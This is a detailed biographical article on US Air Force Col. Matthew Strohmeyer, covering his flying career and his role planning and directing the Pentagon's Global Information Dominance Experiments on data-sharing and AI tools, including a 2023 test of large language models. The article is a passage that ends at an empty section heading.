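# Col. Matthew Strohmeyer: Air Force career and the Global Information Dominance Experiments

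## Who Matthew Strohmeyer is, and the early flying and staff career

Matthew D. Strohmeyer, call sign "Nomad", is a former fighter pilot who became a colonel in the US Air Force. He planned the first Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), in which working military staffs try out data-sharing and artificial intelligence tools, and later directed the series for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Directing GIDE is the main reason for public interest in his career. In 2023 he ran some of the US military's first reported tests of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on classified data. He also described the early results to the press, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by the security news site OODA Loop.

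Little public information is available about Strohmeyer's career before the experiments. Most of it comes from a one-paragraph speaker biography, *COL Matt "Nomad" Strohmeyer*, published by the Potomac Officers Club, which runs events for government officials and contractors. The top of the page lists Strohmeyer as GIDE director, but the biography gives an earlier post, military fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The club probably reused a biography from the fellowship under the newer title. If so, the biography's figures, including his combat hours, are totals as of about 2021.

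### Pilot and instructor

Strohmeyer graduated from the US Air Force Academy in Colorado in 2001. He later flew the F-15E and the T-38, and taught in both.

The F-15E Strike Eagle is a two-seat jet that attacks both ground targets and other aircraft. The pilot sits in front, and a weapon systems officer in the back runs the sensors and most of the weapons. According to the Potomac Officers Club, Strohmeyer was a "mission ready" instructor and evaluator pilot in an operational F-15E squadron, one that deploys to fight rather than existing mainly to train people. Mission-ready aircrew are trained to fly their unit's wartime missions. An instructor pilot brings less experienced pilots up to that standard. An evaluator, whose own flying the squadron trusts, gives the flying examinations that decide whether a pilot keeps the qualification.

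Strohmeyer taught in the T-38, a two-seat supersonic trainer, in both Undergraduate Pilot Training, where new officers earn their wings, and Pilot Instructor Training, where pilots learn to teach. Another Academy graduate's career gives an idea of how long this training takes. That officer spent 14 months as a student pilot at Vance Air Force Base in Oklahoma, then about six months learning to instruct in the T-38 at Randolph Air Force Base in Texas, before returning to Vance to teach, according to the career record that USAFA, the graduates' site, published when he became under secretary of the Air Force. The order of Strohmeyer's F-15E and T-38 tours is not on record, and neither are the bases where he served them.

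He also flew more than 490 combat hours in support of Operation Enduring Freedom, the US name for the war in Afghanistan and some related operations elsewhere. The operation ran from October 2001 to the end of 2014. A lieutenant who graduated from the Academy in 2001 needed roughly two years of training before flying a fighter in combat, so he most likely flew these hours between 2003 and 2014. The biography does not specify the aircraft, but it was probably the F-15E, since the T-38 is a trainer.

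For F-15E crews, much of that war meant close air support, which involved attacking enemy fighters near friendly troops, usually while talking by radio to someone on the ground. Moore's *335th FS pilot, WSO receive DFCs* describes one such case. Captains Aaron Dove and Mike Polidor were on the flight line at Bagram Air Base preparing for a mission when an urgent call for support came in. Both later received the Distinguished Flying Cross for their response. Strohmeyer was not involved in that episode, and there is no comparable published account of his own missions.

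### Command and headquarters posts

Strohmeyer commanded a flight, a detachment and a squadron. A flight here is a section of a squadron, and a detachment is a small unit that works away from its parent organisation. The squadron is the Air Force's basic unit. Its commander, normally a lieutenant colonel, is responsible for its people, discipline and work. An officer generally needs to have commanded a squadron to rise much further. The largest gap in the early record is which squadron Strohmeyer commanded and when, because the squadron's name would also show where he was based and what kind of work he supervised.

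He then appears in two posts at a major command, one of the Air Force's large organisations, each responsible for a region or function. As chief of plans he was responsible for working out how the command would use its forces in future operations. As director of the commander's action group he led a small staff that handled research, drafting and special projects for the commander. Such groups have little formal authority, but they work directly for the commander and can take up problems that belong to no other office. Strohmeyer's next known job was in a similar group at Northern Command, and the experiments grew out of it.

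The Potomac Officers Club does not name the major command, and the only source that does is The Org's *Matt Strohmeyer*, a profile on a site that collects company organisation charts. It lists him as chief of plans at Pacific Air Forces and credits him with helping to develop Agile Combat Employment. Pacific Air Forces is headquartered at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam in Hawaii and supplies the air component of the US command for the Pacific, according to the Wikipedia description at the top of The Washington Times' *Pacific Air Forces* page.

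Agile Combat Employment is a way of operating aircraft from many dispersed bases, which makes them harder to target and helps more of them survive. The Air Force has long concentrated its aircraft at a few large bases, where an enemy with enough accurate missiles could disable many at once. Under the newer scheme, small teams go out from a large base, the hub, to remote or sparsely equipped airfields, the spokes. The teams have no room for a full set of specialists, so each airman must be able to do several jobs. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the example of F-22 fighters flying from a bare-bones base on Tinian, an island about 100 miles from Guam.

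The idea did come from Pacific Air Forces, which makes the credit plausible. It grew out of Rapid Raptor, a 2013 concept for sending a handful of F-22s to a small base with far fewer supplies than usual, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rapid Raptor 2.0* explains. Planners at the command then expanded it from a way of moving one type of aircraft into a way of fighting across a whole region. The secretary of the Air Force toured the Pacific in April 2024 to inspect progress on the idea, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF, CSAF, CMSAF begin Indo-Pacific trip focused on ACE*. Service leaders under the next administration were still putting it into practice in 2026, according to Defense One's *With an eye on China, Air Force hones its hub-and-spoke approach*.

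A chief of plans in Hawaii at the right time would almost certainly have worked on this, but it is unclear whether Strohmeyer was there then. No known Air Force or CSIS page confirms the Pacific posting, and The Org gives no dates for it. "Contributed to" could also mean anything from drafting the concept to commenting on a draft. There is some reason to read the profile's wording loosely, because it describes Strohmeyer as "directing" initiatives at his next command, whereas an official photo caption from September 2020, by Hernandez (2020), in *ABMS Onramp 2*, gives his post as deputy director of the initiatives group. The director was an Army colonel, Matt Eberhart, who appears in another picture from the same press event, CSIS's *ABMS Onramp 2*.

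Hernandez's caption, dated 2 September 2020, shows that Strohmeyer was then a lieutenant colonel and already at Northern Command. He was a colonel by the time CSIS published his work in 2021. His flying tours, three commands and major command posts must all fall within the nineteen years between his graduation and that caption, but none of them has a published start or end date.

### The commands and programmes behind the later career

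The US military services, such as the Army, Navy and Air Force, recruit, train and equip people, and 11 combatant commands direct them in operations. Each command covers either a region or a function, such as transport. Northern Command (NORTHCOM) is the regional command responsible for defending the US homeland, and also supports civil authorities in emergencies. Its commander also heads NORAD, a separate US-Canadian command that watches for threats by air, space and sea and controls the airspace over both countries. A statement to Congress hosted by Air University describes this division of labour.

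Since about 2020, Strohmeyer has worked on the problem that these organisations cannot easily see one another's data. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who had led both NORAD and NORTHCOM, explained how the problem arises in *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control*. Each level of command collects and refines its own data, with no common interface, and stores it in systems that proprietary software or bureaucratic rules close off from everyone else. Commanders at different levels therefore have different information about the same events. When NORTHCOM took charge of the military's COVID-19 response in the United States, its staff at first passed reports up the chain in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides. This took hundreds of hours, and the reports were out of date when they arrived. In *From Data to Insight*, a 2021 CSIS commentary, Strohmeyer and two co-authors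 wrote that military colleagues joked about the impossibility of a Microsoft Teams meeting between people with .mil and .gov accounts.

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's plan for fixing this. "All-domain" means land, sea, air, space and cyberspace together. The plan is an aim shared by many programmes, not a product that someone can buy, and O’Shaughnessy conceded that the department had found it hard even to describe. His own version had four parts:

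- find the authoritative source for each kind of data, and cut out the layers that merely re-enter it
- move the data to a cloud that every level of command can reach, subject to classification
- combine it into one common operating picture, a shared live display of what is happening
- have software look for patterns in it, anticipate what may come next and generate options

He thought the last part, which is the part that involves AI, was the most important. The Pentagon later added a C for "Combined" to include allies, making the name CJADC2.

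The Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) is the digital infrastructure the Air Force set out to build for JADC2, a goal shared by all the services. Major Sam Rosenberg, a planner on the ABMS team at NORAD and NORTHCOM, described it to The Watch, NORTHCOM's journal, as a "system of systems" linking sensors, weapons and command posts. The Air Force called its early ABMS demonstrations onramps, and Strohmeyer was photographed with reporters at the second one.

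GIDE addressed the same problem from the perspective of the headquarters staffs who would have to use the tools. NORTHCOM ran the first experiment in December 2020. Mitchell's short awards profile, *Col. Matthew Strohmeyer*, describes the series as a test of the technologies and concepts that make up CJADC2. The series restarted under CDAO in February 2023, and some later accounts, including the Potomac Officers Club's *Speaker News*, give that date as the launch. The Pentagon had created CDAO in 2022 by merging its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with several other data and software offices. CDAO is part of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, above the individual services and commands.

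The Department of Defense now also goes by the name Department of War. Official websites have applied the new name to older material. For example, U.S. Northern Command's *DoW Support to Operation Allies Welcome* uses it in an account of the reception of Afghan evacuees in 2021. Documents from the years of the early experiments use the older name.

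## Planning the first experiments at Northern Command, 2019 to 2021

Strohmeyer was deputy director of the commander's initiatives group at the headquarters that NORAD and NORTHCOM share in Colorado. He was then development lead for JADC2, the Pentagon's data-sharing plan, in the headquarters' J8 directorate, the part of a joint staff that usually works out what equipment a command needs and how to pay for it. The Potomac Officers Club lists both posts without dates.

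Photo captions and press reports supply some dates, although they differ on his rank. He was a lieutenant colonel and NORTHCOM's "scenario coordinator" at a demonstration in Florida on 18 December 2019, according to Garcia's caption in *Advanced Battle Management Systems Demo* (2019). Hernandez recorded that he was deputy director in September 2020, still as a lieutenant colonel. Federal News Network also gave him that rank in an undated report on a talk he gave as JADC2 development lead. The report describes General Glen VanHerck as commander of NORTHCOM, so it dates from August 2020 or later. By March 2021 he was "Col." in *NORTHCOM Developing, Testing AI Tools To Implement JADC2*, a Breaking Defense interview he gave in the same job.

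He most likely moved to J8 as a lieutenant colonel and became a colonel between September 2020 and March 2021. People in the US military address officers of both ranks as "Colonel", so the March report could have his rank wrong, but he was certainly a colonel by late 2021.

### The two Air Force demonstrations

Strohmeyer was the lead planner for the Air Force's first two ABMS onramps, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force ran the technology programme, and NORTHCOM supplied the military problem. Preston Dunlap, the Air Force's chief architect, said the service picked NORTHCOM because it faced so many challenges in protecting the United States (Janes, 2020). NORTHCOM had also been trying out commercial software against cruise missiles and drones. Its staff described their problems to companies instead of asking for specific products, O'Shaughnessy wrote.

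The first onramp ran for three days at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and ended on 18 December 2019. QF-16s, which are F-16 fighters converted into target drones, simulated cruise missiles heading for the United States. When sensors detected one, new software and a mesh network, in which each radio can link directly to others, passed the information on. The recipients were a Navy destroyer in the Gulf of Mexico, F-35 and F-22 fighters, an Army rocket launcher unit and special forces on the ground, according to Air Force Materiel Command. Defense News' *Behind the scenes of the US Air Force’s second test* (2020) reported that participants tested 28 capabilities, including a link between SpaceX's Starlink satellites and an AC-130 gunship. Strohmeyer briefed the senior leaders who came to watch on the last day.

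Strohmeyer shared the planning with others. The Watch's *Perfecting the Kill Chain* (2020) calls Major Sam Rosenberg "a lead planner" on the same team, and O'Shaughnessy's article credits the command's staff in general without naming Strohmeyer.

The pandemic delayed the second onramp until 3 September 2020. It was much more ambitious, with about 1,500 military personnel and 60 industry teams working across four test ranges and a temporary control centre at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. NORTHCOM and Space Command planned the scenario, in which Russia first acted against US interests overseas and the United States moved forces to deter it. Cyber attacks followed, then the jamming and laser dazzling of satellites, and finally six cruise missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *ABMS Demo Proves AI Chops For C2* (2020). Target drones over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico stood in for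 the missiles.

The planners wanted to replace a procedure that took about 12 minutes. At NORAD, someone who saw a possible threat on radar made a phone call, someone else typed the details into a chat service, and others reported what aircraft were available. They had no shared view of the situation. A colonel then heard the information by phone and decided whether the threat was real, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Smart’ Bullet Downs Cruise Missile in 2nd ABMS Test* (2020). At the onramp, software put sensor tracks and air base readiness on one screen, and commanders could pick a response from a menu. In about half the cases, the strike order went digitally to the weapon's operator, with no phone call or chat message, Dunlap said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moving from Situational Awareness to C2* (2020).

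An Army howitzer shot down one of the drones with a hypervelocity projectile, but Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, declined to say whether the defenders had stopped all six. Links between the ranges dropped out during the day. In rehearsal, some data had arrived up to five minutes late because the software was running over the military's secret-level network, which prioritizes security over speed.

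VanHerck, who had taken command only the month before, told reporters that he was no longer a sceptic about the AI. Roper disagreed about the software that generated courses of action (suggested plans for a commander to choose from), saying it had "more work to do". Roper's judgement deserves more weight because he was promoting ABMS and had reason to praise it. NORTHCOM planners also discussed the event with the press on condition of anonymity. Strohmeyer spoke to reporters at Andrews too, but no evidence links him to any of the published remarks.

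### Three software tools

VanHerck thought ABMS concentrated too much on the last stage of an attack, when someone has to shoot the missile down. He wanted warning early enough to discourage the attack. Strohmeyer explained the change by working backwards from a cruise missile launch, asking when a crew loaded the missile onto the aircraft, what the aircraft was doing before that, and what a normal day at its base looks like. If software could learn the answers, it could alert staff when the routine changed.

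In the March 2021 interview he described three tools, each at a different stage of development.

Pathfinder had already been in use for about six months. It takes raw feeds from military and civil aviation radars across North America, Hawaii and Guam and combines them into one picture. Older systems gave the air defence staff only processed data, with much of the original signal filtered out. In *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), VanHerck said that about 98 percent of the data from the North Warning System, the radar chain across the far north of the continent, had previously gone unanalysed, and that Pathfinder could assess all of it.

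Much of what a radar picks up is weather, birds and clutter, so the figure does not mean NORAD had been missing 98 percent of aircraft. It is also probably rough. Two months later VanHerck used the same figure for data that organisations did not share, according to The Watch's *USNORTHCOM commander* (2021). His example then was a 2015 gyrocopter flight that the sensors available that day had failed to identify.

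Strohmeyer credited Pathfinder to J6 (the directorate for communications and computing) and its outside partners, including the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. He explained and tested the tool, but there is no sign that he built it.

NORTHCOM was also testing a separate tool in its command centres that combined satellite images, intercepted signals and data on US and rival forces to detect changes in rivals' routine activity. VanHerck gave the example of a car park at a site important to a rival. Software counts the cars over time to establish the usual number, and staff decide how large a change should trigger an alert. After an alert, they can point a satellite at the site for a closer look, and a person judges whether the change is significant. Car parks also fill up for innocent reasons, so the tool's value depends heavily on how many false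 alarms it produces, a figure NORTHCOM has not published.

The remaining tool, still a prototype, turned the data from the other two into a shared 3D picture with pop-up alerts, so that several commands could work out a response together. NORTHCOM had first used a very early version at the second onramp.

Strohmeyer was comfortable giving users unfinished software. He said at the event Federal News Network covered that the military should "take an 80%" solution, put it in the field and see whether it worked. The GIDE series roughly followed this approach, with working staffs as the users.

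### GIDE 1 and GIDE 2

GIDE 1, in December 2020, was a tabletop exercise in which participants discussed a scenario and worked through it on computers, without moving any forces. U.S. Northern Command (2021) lists four other combatant commands that took part: Southern, Indo-Pacific, Transportation and Strategic. The Pentagon's intelligence under secretary also took part.

The organisers fed an algorithm past signals intelligence and satellite imagery of rival forces on the move. It generated possible enemy plans and recommended responses, and the participating commands saw the same warnings at the same time. Strohmeyer considered the collaboration the main advance. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that commands had previously not worked together on a problem until it reached the Pentagon's most senior leaders, whereas in GIDE 1 they began at "the very lowest level".

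GIDE 2 followed on 22 and 23 March 2021. Strohmeyer had expected nine of the 11 combatant commands, and all 11 came. NORTHCOM paired the experiment with Amalgam Dart, a NORAD exercise with real aircraft in the Arctic, because he wanted to test the software "against real things that are out in the world". He described beforehand how one part would work:

1. US bombers fly towards North America, playing the enemy.
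2. The software fuses radar data to show where they are.
3. It also pulls in live data from each of NORTHCOM's homeland defence airfields.
4. For each bomber, it works out which fighters or other assets could intercept it, how long each option would take and how likely it is to succeed.
5. It recommends the best option, and updates the recommendation as the situation changes.
6. A human looks at the options and decides what to launch.

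The nearest fighters are not always the right ones, because they may be short of fuel or needed more against another threat. Under the old procedure, the officer in charge had to work this out from phone calls while the bombers approached. Strohmeyer argued that the software would assemble this information, leaving the officer more time and more options. How much human judgment adds then depends on whether officers really question the software's top recommendation. NORTHCOM has not said how often they chose a different option.

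Strohmeyer attributed this job to Pathfinder. After the event, however, NORTHCOM named the three tools as Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia, without explaining how they matched his descriptions. Lattice is made by Anduril, a defence start-up that had also taken part in the second onramp. An Anduril executive told Defense News at the time that the company was building a feature to recommend which weapon to use against which target. Pathfinder may therefore have supplied the radar picture while Lattice ranked the options.

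GIDE 2 also drew on Project Brown Heron, an Air Force effort to combine separate sets of data. Staff planning flights could look up which aircraft were available instead of phoning to ask. Strohmeyer, who planned the experiment, said the commands' overwhelming reaction was to ask why they were not already using these tools in operations.

### GIDE 3 and the reported results

GIDE 3 ran from 8 to 15 July 2021. All 11 commands took part again, and some allied countries sent observers. The experiment had three stages, according to NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*.

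The first stage focused on earlier warning. The team gathered early signs of trouble from 120 days of world events and used real alerts to draw attention to what rivals were doing. The second focused on contested logistics, the problem of moving troops and supplies while an enemy interferes. VanHerck gave the example of losing the Panama Canal, after which commands would have to quickly discuss the effect on their plans, find other routes and judge the risk of each.

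In the last stage, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center demonstrated Matchmaker, which offered options for deterring a crisis or defending in a conflict. Real units at a training centre in Alpena, Michigan, faced a mock enemy and shared data through the cloud with Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. Strohmeyer said that machines supplied options in real time, replacing analysis in PowerPoint and Excel, and that humans made the final decisions.

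At a Pentagon briefing on 28 July, VanHerck reported that the experiment had given earlier warning, by "days" instead of minutes or hours, and had sped up decisions. In some instances the commander's decision cycle shrank from days to minutes, according to Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021). Much of the gain in speed came from software examining, within minutes, images that would otherwise have waited for an analyst. VanHerck had also talked about getting three extra days' notice of Russia's build-up near Ukraine that spring, but in his interview with Breaking Defense he presented this as a hypothetical case, not a result of the experiment.

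These claims are hard to assess because almost everything known about the three experiments comes from the people who ran them. No measured results appear to be public, such as counts of correct warnings, false alarms or missed events, or timed comparisons with a staff using the old methods. Some of these results may exist but be secret, since much of GIDE 3 is classified, according to the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021).

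The data also made the test easier. Colonel David Morgan, who headed NORAD and NORTHCOM's experimentation division, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the first three experiments had mainly applied AI to historical data. When organisers already know what a rival went on to do, they know which signs were worth noticing, unlike staff watching events unfold.

*Defense Command and Control* (2025), by Congress's Government Accountability Office, is the main outside review. It mostly covers the experiments that the Pentagon ran from 2023, and it found that lessons from GIDE had not spread widely through the Defense Department.

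At the July briefing, a reporter asked whether the warnings could become self-fulfilling if commanders read a rival's intentions into ambiguous data and acted on them. VanHerck replied that humans still made all the decisions. He thought the tools would make escalation less likely, because leaders who learn of a move late have fewer ways to respond. This is a fair point about accurate warnings, but it does less to address false ones, which could lead a commander to move forces and alarm a rival who had been planning nothing.

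### Who paid for the tools

NORTHCOM could run experiments, but it could not buy the software and supply it to the other commands, which is normally the job of the military services and defence agencies. Strohmeyer told Breaking Defense that each prototype had a service or agency paying for it and handling the contracts. One of these backers was Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find people and objects in intelligence imagery. For GIDE 3, Dunlap's office in the Air Force provided significant money and staff.

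The arrangement let a small team at one headquarters move quickly, but it left nobody responsible for the tools once an experiment ended. Strohmeyer planned for the services to incorporate them into their own programmes. VanHerck hoped to hand them to someone in the Pentagon who could field and maintain them, and intended to make his case to the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He admitted in July 2021 that he did not know exactly how to proceed.

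C4ISRNET's *NORTHCOM wants millions more for AI and data handling* (2022) reported that by the following spring NORTHCOM was asking Congress for more AI money through its annual wish list of items left out of the budget request.

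## The CSIS fellowship and the restart of the experiments at the Pentagon, 2021 to 2023

By late 2021 Strohmeyer had left Northern Command for Washington, where he became a military fellow at CSIS. The services send some officers to think tanks, usually for about a year, to write and meet people who work on policy. He remained on active duty, according to his author page at Defense One. The fellowship's start and end dates are not public.

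There are two known publications from this period. Both concern the problem of unshared data that he had worked on at NORTHCOM.

### Two articles on scattered data

Strohmeyer wrote *From Data to Insight*, the 2021 commentary for CSIS, with Emily Harding, deputy director of the think tank's International Security Program, and McKenzie Richardson, an intern there. It concerns the "gray zone", meaning hostile activity short of war, such as disinformation and cyber intrusions. Signs of this activity tend to be faint and scattered. The three thought that buying more sensors, the obvious response, could on its own make matters worse. Each new sensor brings its own data format and sharing rules, and analysts then spend their time struggling with the rules. Meanwhile policymakers, who know how much the sensors collect, assume that nobody can surprise them.

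Part of the trouble is how governments buy things. The easiest and cheapest way to get a new sensor is often to buy a complete package, with the manufacturer's own software for storing and processing the data. The package works well by itself, but the data stay in the manufacturer's system.

The commentary gives an example of what analysts could do with combined data. Suppose people at a building known for disinformation work start keeping different hours, which suggests a target in another time zone, and a private military company begins hiring heavily at about the same time. Software that could search both sets of data might alert an analyst to a new operation.

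The main recommendations were:

- use the government's buying power to get software on open terms instead of a fixed number of licences, and set money aside to convert old data into formats that other systems can read
- buy cloud services that work with one another, with close oversight from Congress (the government spent an estimated $6.6 billion on cloud services in fiscal year 2020)
- write contracts around the result the government wants, not a detailed list of requirements, so that the product can change
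- hire technical staff quickly, with senior technologists helping to write the hiring guidelines

The three also wanted agencies to use more unclassified data, which would avoid only some of the difficulty. Agencies have good reason to keep some databases separate, because an intruder who gets into one does not then get everything. Somebody still has to decide who may see what, and this caused Strohmeyer trouble in 2023.

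The commentary presents GIDE as a leading example of the right approach, and supports this mostly with quotations from General VanHerck. Strohmeyer had planned those experiments, but his author note identifies him only as an Air Force military fellow. The praise for GIDE is therefore not independent evidence that it worked. General Atomics, a maker of military drones, helped fund the commentary, although CSIS states that the views are the authors' own. The argument about contracts does not depend on GIDE and is the stronger part of the piece.

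Strohmeyer's other article, *Inside the Data-Driven Operation that Moved Afghan Refugees from Dulles to Safe Havens*, appeared in Defense One. He wrote it with Grace Hwang, Erol Yayboke and Lieutenant Colonel Michelle Macander, a Marine who was also a military fellow at CSIS, according to Defense One's page for Macander.

On 22 August 2021, a week after Kabul fell to the Taliban, Brigadier General Mark Weber of the Montana Air National Guard was called to Washington to move Afghan evacuees from Dulles International Airport to housing at eight military bases. If his team underestimated the number of evacuees, the bases could run short of beds, food and medical care, while an overestimate would mean aircraft left partly empty.

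The team needed data from 15 government and non-government agencies on four continents, and many of their systems were incompatible. On the first day it learned that eight airliners with a total of 2,000 seats were on their way to Dulles, but not how many people were on board. Staff working in a hotel conference room had to phone the departure points, the bases and the agencies to find out. Some of the answers were already out of date, and one site would release only officially approved figures, which could be four hours old.

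Data specialists from the Air Force, the Army and the Joint Staff had meanwhile begun combining the records in a commercial cloud program, and NORTHCOM's commander told his staff to help. Engineers from the software company were on a train from New York within 30 minutes of hearing about the job. The system went live after 36 hours of work. It started with data from a few agencies and took in more each day.

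After the change, updates came as often as every three seconds, whereas people had previously gathered the spreadsheet data every eight hours. Weber's team also used the system to find a deaf boy separated from his family. By 14 September the team had moved 55,655 people without exceeding capacity at any point on the route.

Strohmeyer and his co-authors considered the software critical to this success, but their own account leaves some doubt about how much it helped. It very probably did help, since Weber's staff were working 16-hour days or longer, though in the first three days the team had already handled thousands of people by phone and spreadsheet without running out of space. The three-second figure also probably describes how often the system refreshed, not how recent the information was. If a base reported its free beds every four hours, the software would keep showing the old number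 until the next report.

It is not clear whether Strohmeyer took part in the operation. Defense One's page for him lists no other articles, though CSIS may have published more of his work.

### The move to CDAO

NORTHCOM ran a fourth experiment, about which little is public. The series then stopped for months, according to Defense News (2023), or for more than a year, according to Breaking Defense's *In next Global Information Dominance Experiments, CDAO looking to speed allied info-sharing* (2023).

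Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set up CDAO in February 2022. That year she told it to remake GIDE, with an experiment planned every 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *What’s next for the US military’s Global Information Dominance Experiments* (2024). CDAO could also help with VanHerck's unsolved problem of who would buy the tools for every command, because Congress had given it authority to buy software. In his *Statement for the Record* (2023), Craig Martell, its first head, told a House subcommittee that he planned to use this authority to give the combatant commands a reliable way to get commercial applications while the government kept its rights over the data. Strohmeyer had argued for something similar at CSIS, but there is no evidence that his commentary influenced the plan.

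Neither the date Strohmeyer joined CDAO nor his first title there is public. His name first appears on 30 January 2023, when Dietlin (2023), in *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments*, quoted him as "GIDE V Mission Commander", a role in one experiment and not necessarily his post in the office. An experiment on this scale takes months to prepare, so he probably joined during 2022, perhaps directly from the fellowship. By March 2024 he was CDAO's division chief for JADC2 experimentation, according to DefenseScoop.

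### GIDE 5 and GIDE 6

GIDE 5 took place from 30 January to 2 February 2023. CDAO ran it with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and people took part at the Pentagon, at several combatant commands and online. One aim was to find out what stopped the services and commands from sharing data, whether policy, security rules, poor connections or awkward software. The other was to show that data and AI could improve staff work, from deterring an enemy to choosing targets.

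Dietlin's official release presented GIDE 5 as the first joint, global experiment of its level and scale. Nextgov's *DOD’s emerging tech experiments will continue to support CJADC2, official says* (2024) similarly described the 2023 series as the first to cover the whole Pentagon and all the combatant commands. All 11 commands had already taken part in GIDE 2 and GIDE 3, so these claims need some qualification. The clearer change was in who ran the experiments. A regional command had run the earlier ones by inviting its equals to join, whereas CDAO ran the 2023 series with the deputy secretary's backing.

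CDAO also promised to measure results. Martell said his team would do more than ask participants for a thumbs up or thumbs down, and was working out how to tell whether a task had become faster. Strohmeyer said he had a "metrics-based approach" for assessing GIDE 5. Few of the measurements are public.

GIDE 6 was much longer, running from 5 June to 26 July 2023. Strohmeyer said the extra time would let the team push its systems further, according to CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Sixth Global Information Dominance Experiment* (2023). Participants worked on a shared data layer that did not depend on any one company's software, so CDAO could try different AI models on the same data.

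Some of the problems the team found had little to do with AI. Strohmeyer told a conference in February 2024 that when the Pentagon wanted a single global plan, each combatant command sent in its options by slides, emails, conversations and video calls, and the Joint Staff had to combine them. This took hundreds of hours and hundreds of emails, according to Breaking Defense's *How GIDE grows* (2024). His team spent much of the time between GIDE 6 and GIDE 7 designing simpler procedures.

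In July 2023, Greg Little, a senior CDAO official, publicly described one result of this kind of work. He said that operational planning had taken about 15 hours in GIDE 3 and GIDE 4, and that the team had cut this to almost an hour and a half. He attributed the improvement to looking at "how to do it differently", so new procedures may have contributed as much as new software. He did not say whether the planners had the same task each time or whether the faster plans were as good.

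GIDE 6 also showed how hard it was to include allies. Strohmeyer recalled that American staff looked at the British participants' screens and realised some of the data was missing. Connecting the computers was not enough to fix this, because policy might also forbid sharing the data. In the next experiment, Little wanted to measure how quickly officials could settle a policy dispute about sharing data with the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would let them practise before a crisis.

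### The language model test

While GIDE 6 was under way, CDAO tried out large language models. Margaret Palmieri, the office's deputy head, said staff had tested five to see how they worked and whether the office could train them on Defense Department data, Breaking Defense reported. Strohmeyer described the work to Bloomberg, which published its report on 6 July 2023, and OODA Loop summarized that report.

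Staff gave the models secret-level operational information so that the answers would concern real military matters. In one test, a model answered a request for information in about ten minutes. Such requests often take days and pass through several people. Strohmeyer called an initial test "highly successful" and "very fast", but said the technology was not "ready for primetime right now". The wider purpose was to see whether the models could help staff plan a response if tensions with China got worse.

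CDAO did not name the models. Scale AI, a US company that prepares data for AI systems and sells software to the military, said its Donovan system was one of the five. The Pentagon has not said publicly how accurate the models were, how many requests they answered or how staff checked the answers.

The ten-minute figure is of limited use without a measure of accuracy. Language models in 2023 often produced false statements that read as smoothly as true ones. If an officer had to check every line against the original reports, much of the time saved would be lost. Mistakes are fairly easy to catch when a model only has to find an existing document, but much harder when it summarizes twenty reports. Strohmeyer's caution was therefore reasonable, though people can easily leave that caution out when they repeat the ten-minute figure. CDAO later ran a blind test of an AI tool on a logistics task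 in GIDE 9.

Hicks later created Task Force Lima to find military uses for generative AI and limit its risks. Martell (2024) said in *Statement for the Record* that CDAO was also developing a way to judge whether a language model was mature enough for a particular job. In 2026 the Pentagon approved AI from eight companies for its secret networks, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Service members can now use military versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work, according to Fortune (2026).

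### GIDE 7, GIDE 8 and the first CJADC2 capability

Few details are public about GIDE 7, which took place between the end of July and early December 2023. A list of CDAO news releases that runs to July 2024 has no entry for it. Little's remarks suggest that the team planned to work on sharing with allies and to add more datasets.

GIDE 8 ran from 4 to 15 December 2023, with people from all the services and combatant commands, the Joint Staff and allied countries. Strohmeyer's title was by then "Experiment Director", according to a Department of Defense news release issued during the experiment. Participants worked through imagined global crises and developed new procedures. During the earlier experiments that year, the organisers had also followed real events in a separate test environment, which left them with working data connections that staff could use in a crisis.

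The aim was to have a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 by the end of the year. The phrase adapts "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for a basic product that is released early and improved as users find faults. Martell explained that "capability" replaced "product" because CJADC2 combines software with staff procedures. Strohmeyer told Nextgov that CJADC2 was a way of fighting in which the whole force shares its data and decision-making systems, "not a single thing we buy". He called GIDE 8 "our delivery event".

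The Pentagon declared that it had reached the goal during GIDE 8, and Hicks said in February 2024 that the capability was "real and ready". Before the experiment, the official aims had covered both global integration, in which the Joint Staff and the commands plan together across regions, and joint fires, in which the services combine their weapons against a target. The declaration that Martell reported in his testimony to Congress covered only global integration. He said the capability was available for use and that the 2023 series had worked with live data on operational networks, an advance on the first three experiments, which had used mostly historical data. He did not say how many staffs were using it or how often.

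US and British participants were sharing data by GIDE 8. Strohmeyer was open, at least in general terms, about things going wrong. He told contractors that he wanted them to fail, because failures showed the team what to fix. Hicks had warned him that she would ask where he had failed, and that having no answer would count as a failure. No list of the failures appears to be public.

Participants complained about the pace, and some asked Strohmeyer for one or two experiments a year instead of four. He apologised for the pain but refused to slow down. Breaking Defense reported that he argued a war would leave no time to develop new methods, and that he took his examples from places where he had served. He had spent about three years at Pacific Air Forces headquarters in Hawaii, where he walked past bullet holes left by Japanese aircraft in 1941. This confirms the Pacific posting listed by The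 Org, but neither source gives dates. He had also spent three years at Lakenheath, an air base in England, where he learned how the Royal Air Force had combined radar and radio into a system for directing its fighters before the German air attacks of 1940. US F-15E squadrons fly from Lakenheath, so this was probably one of his flying tours.

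## Directing the experiments in 2024, and what is known of the career since

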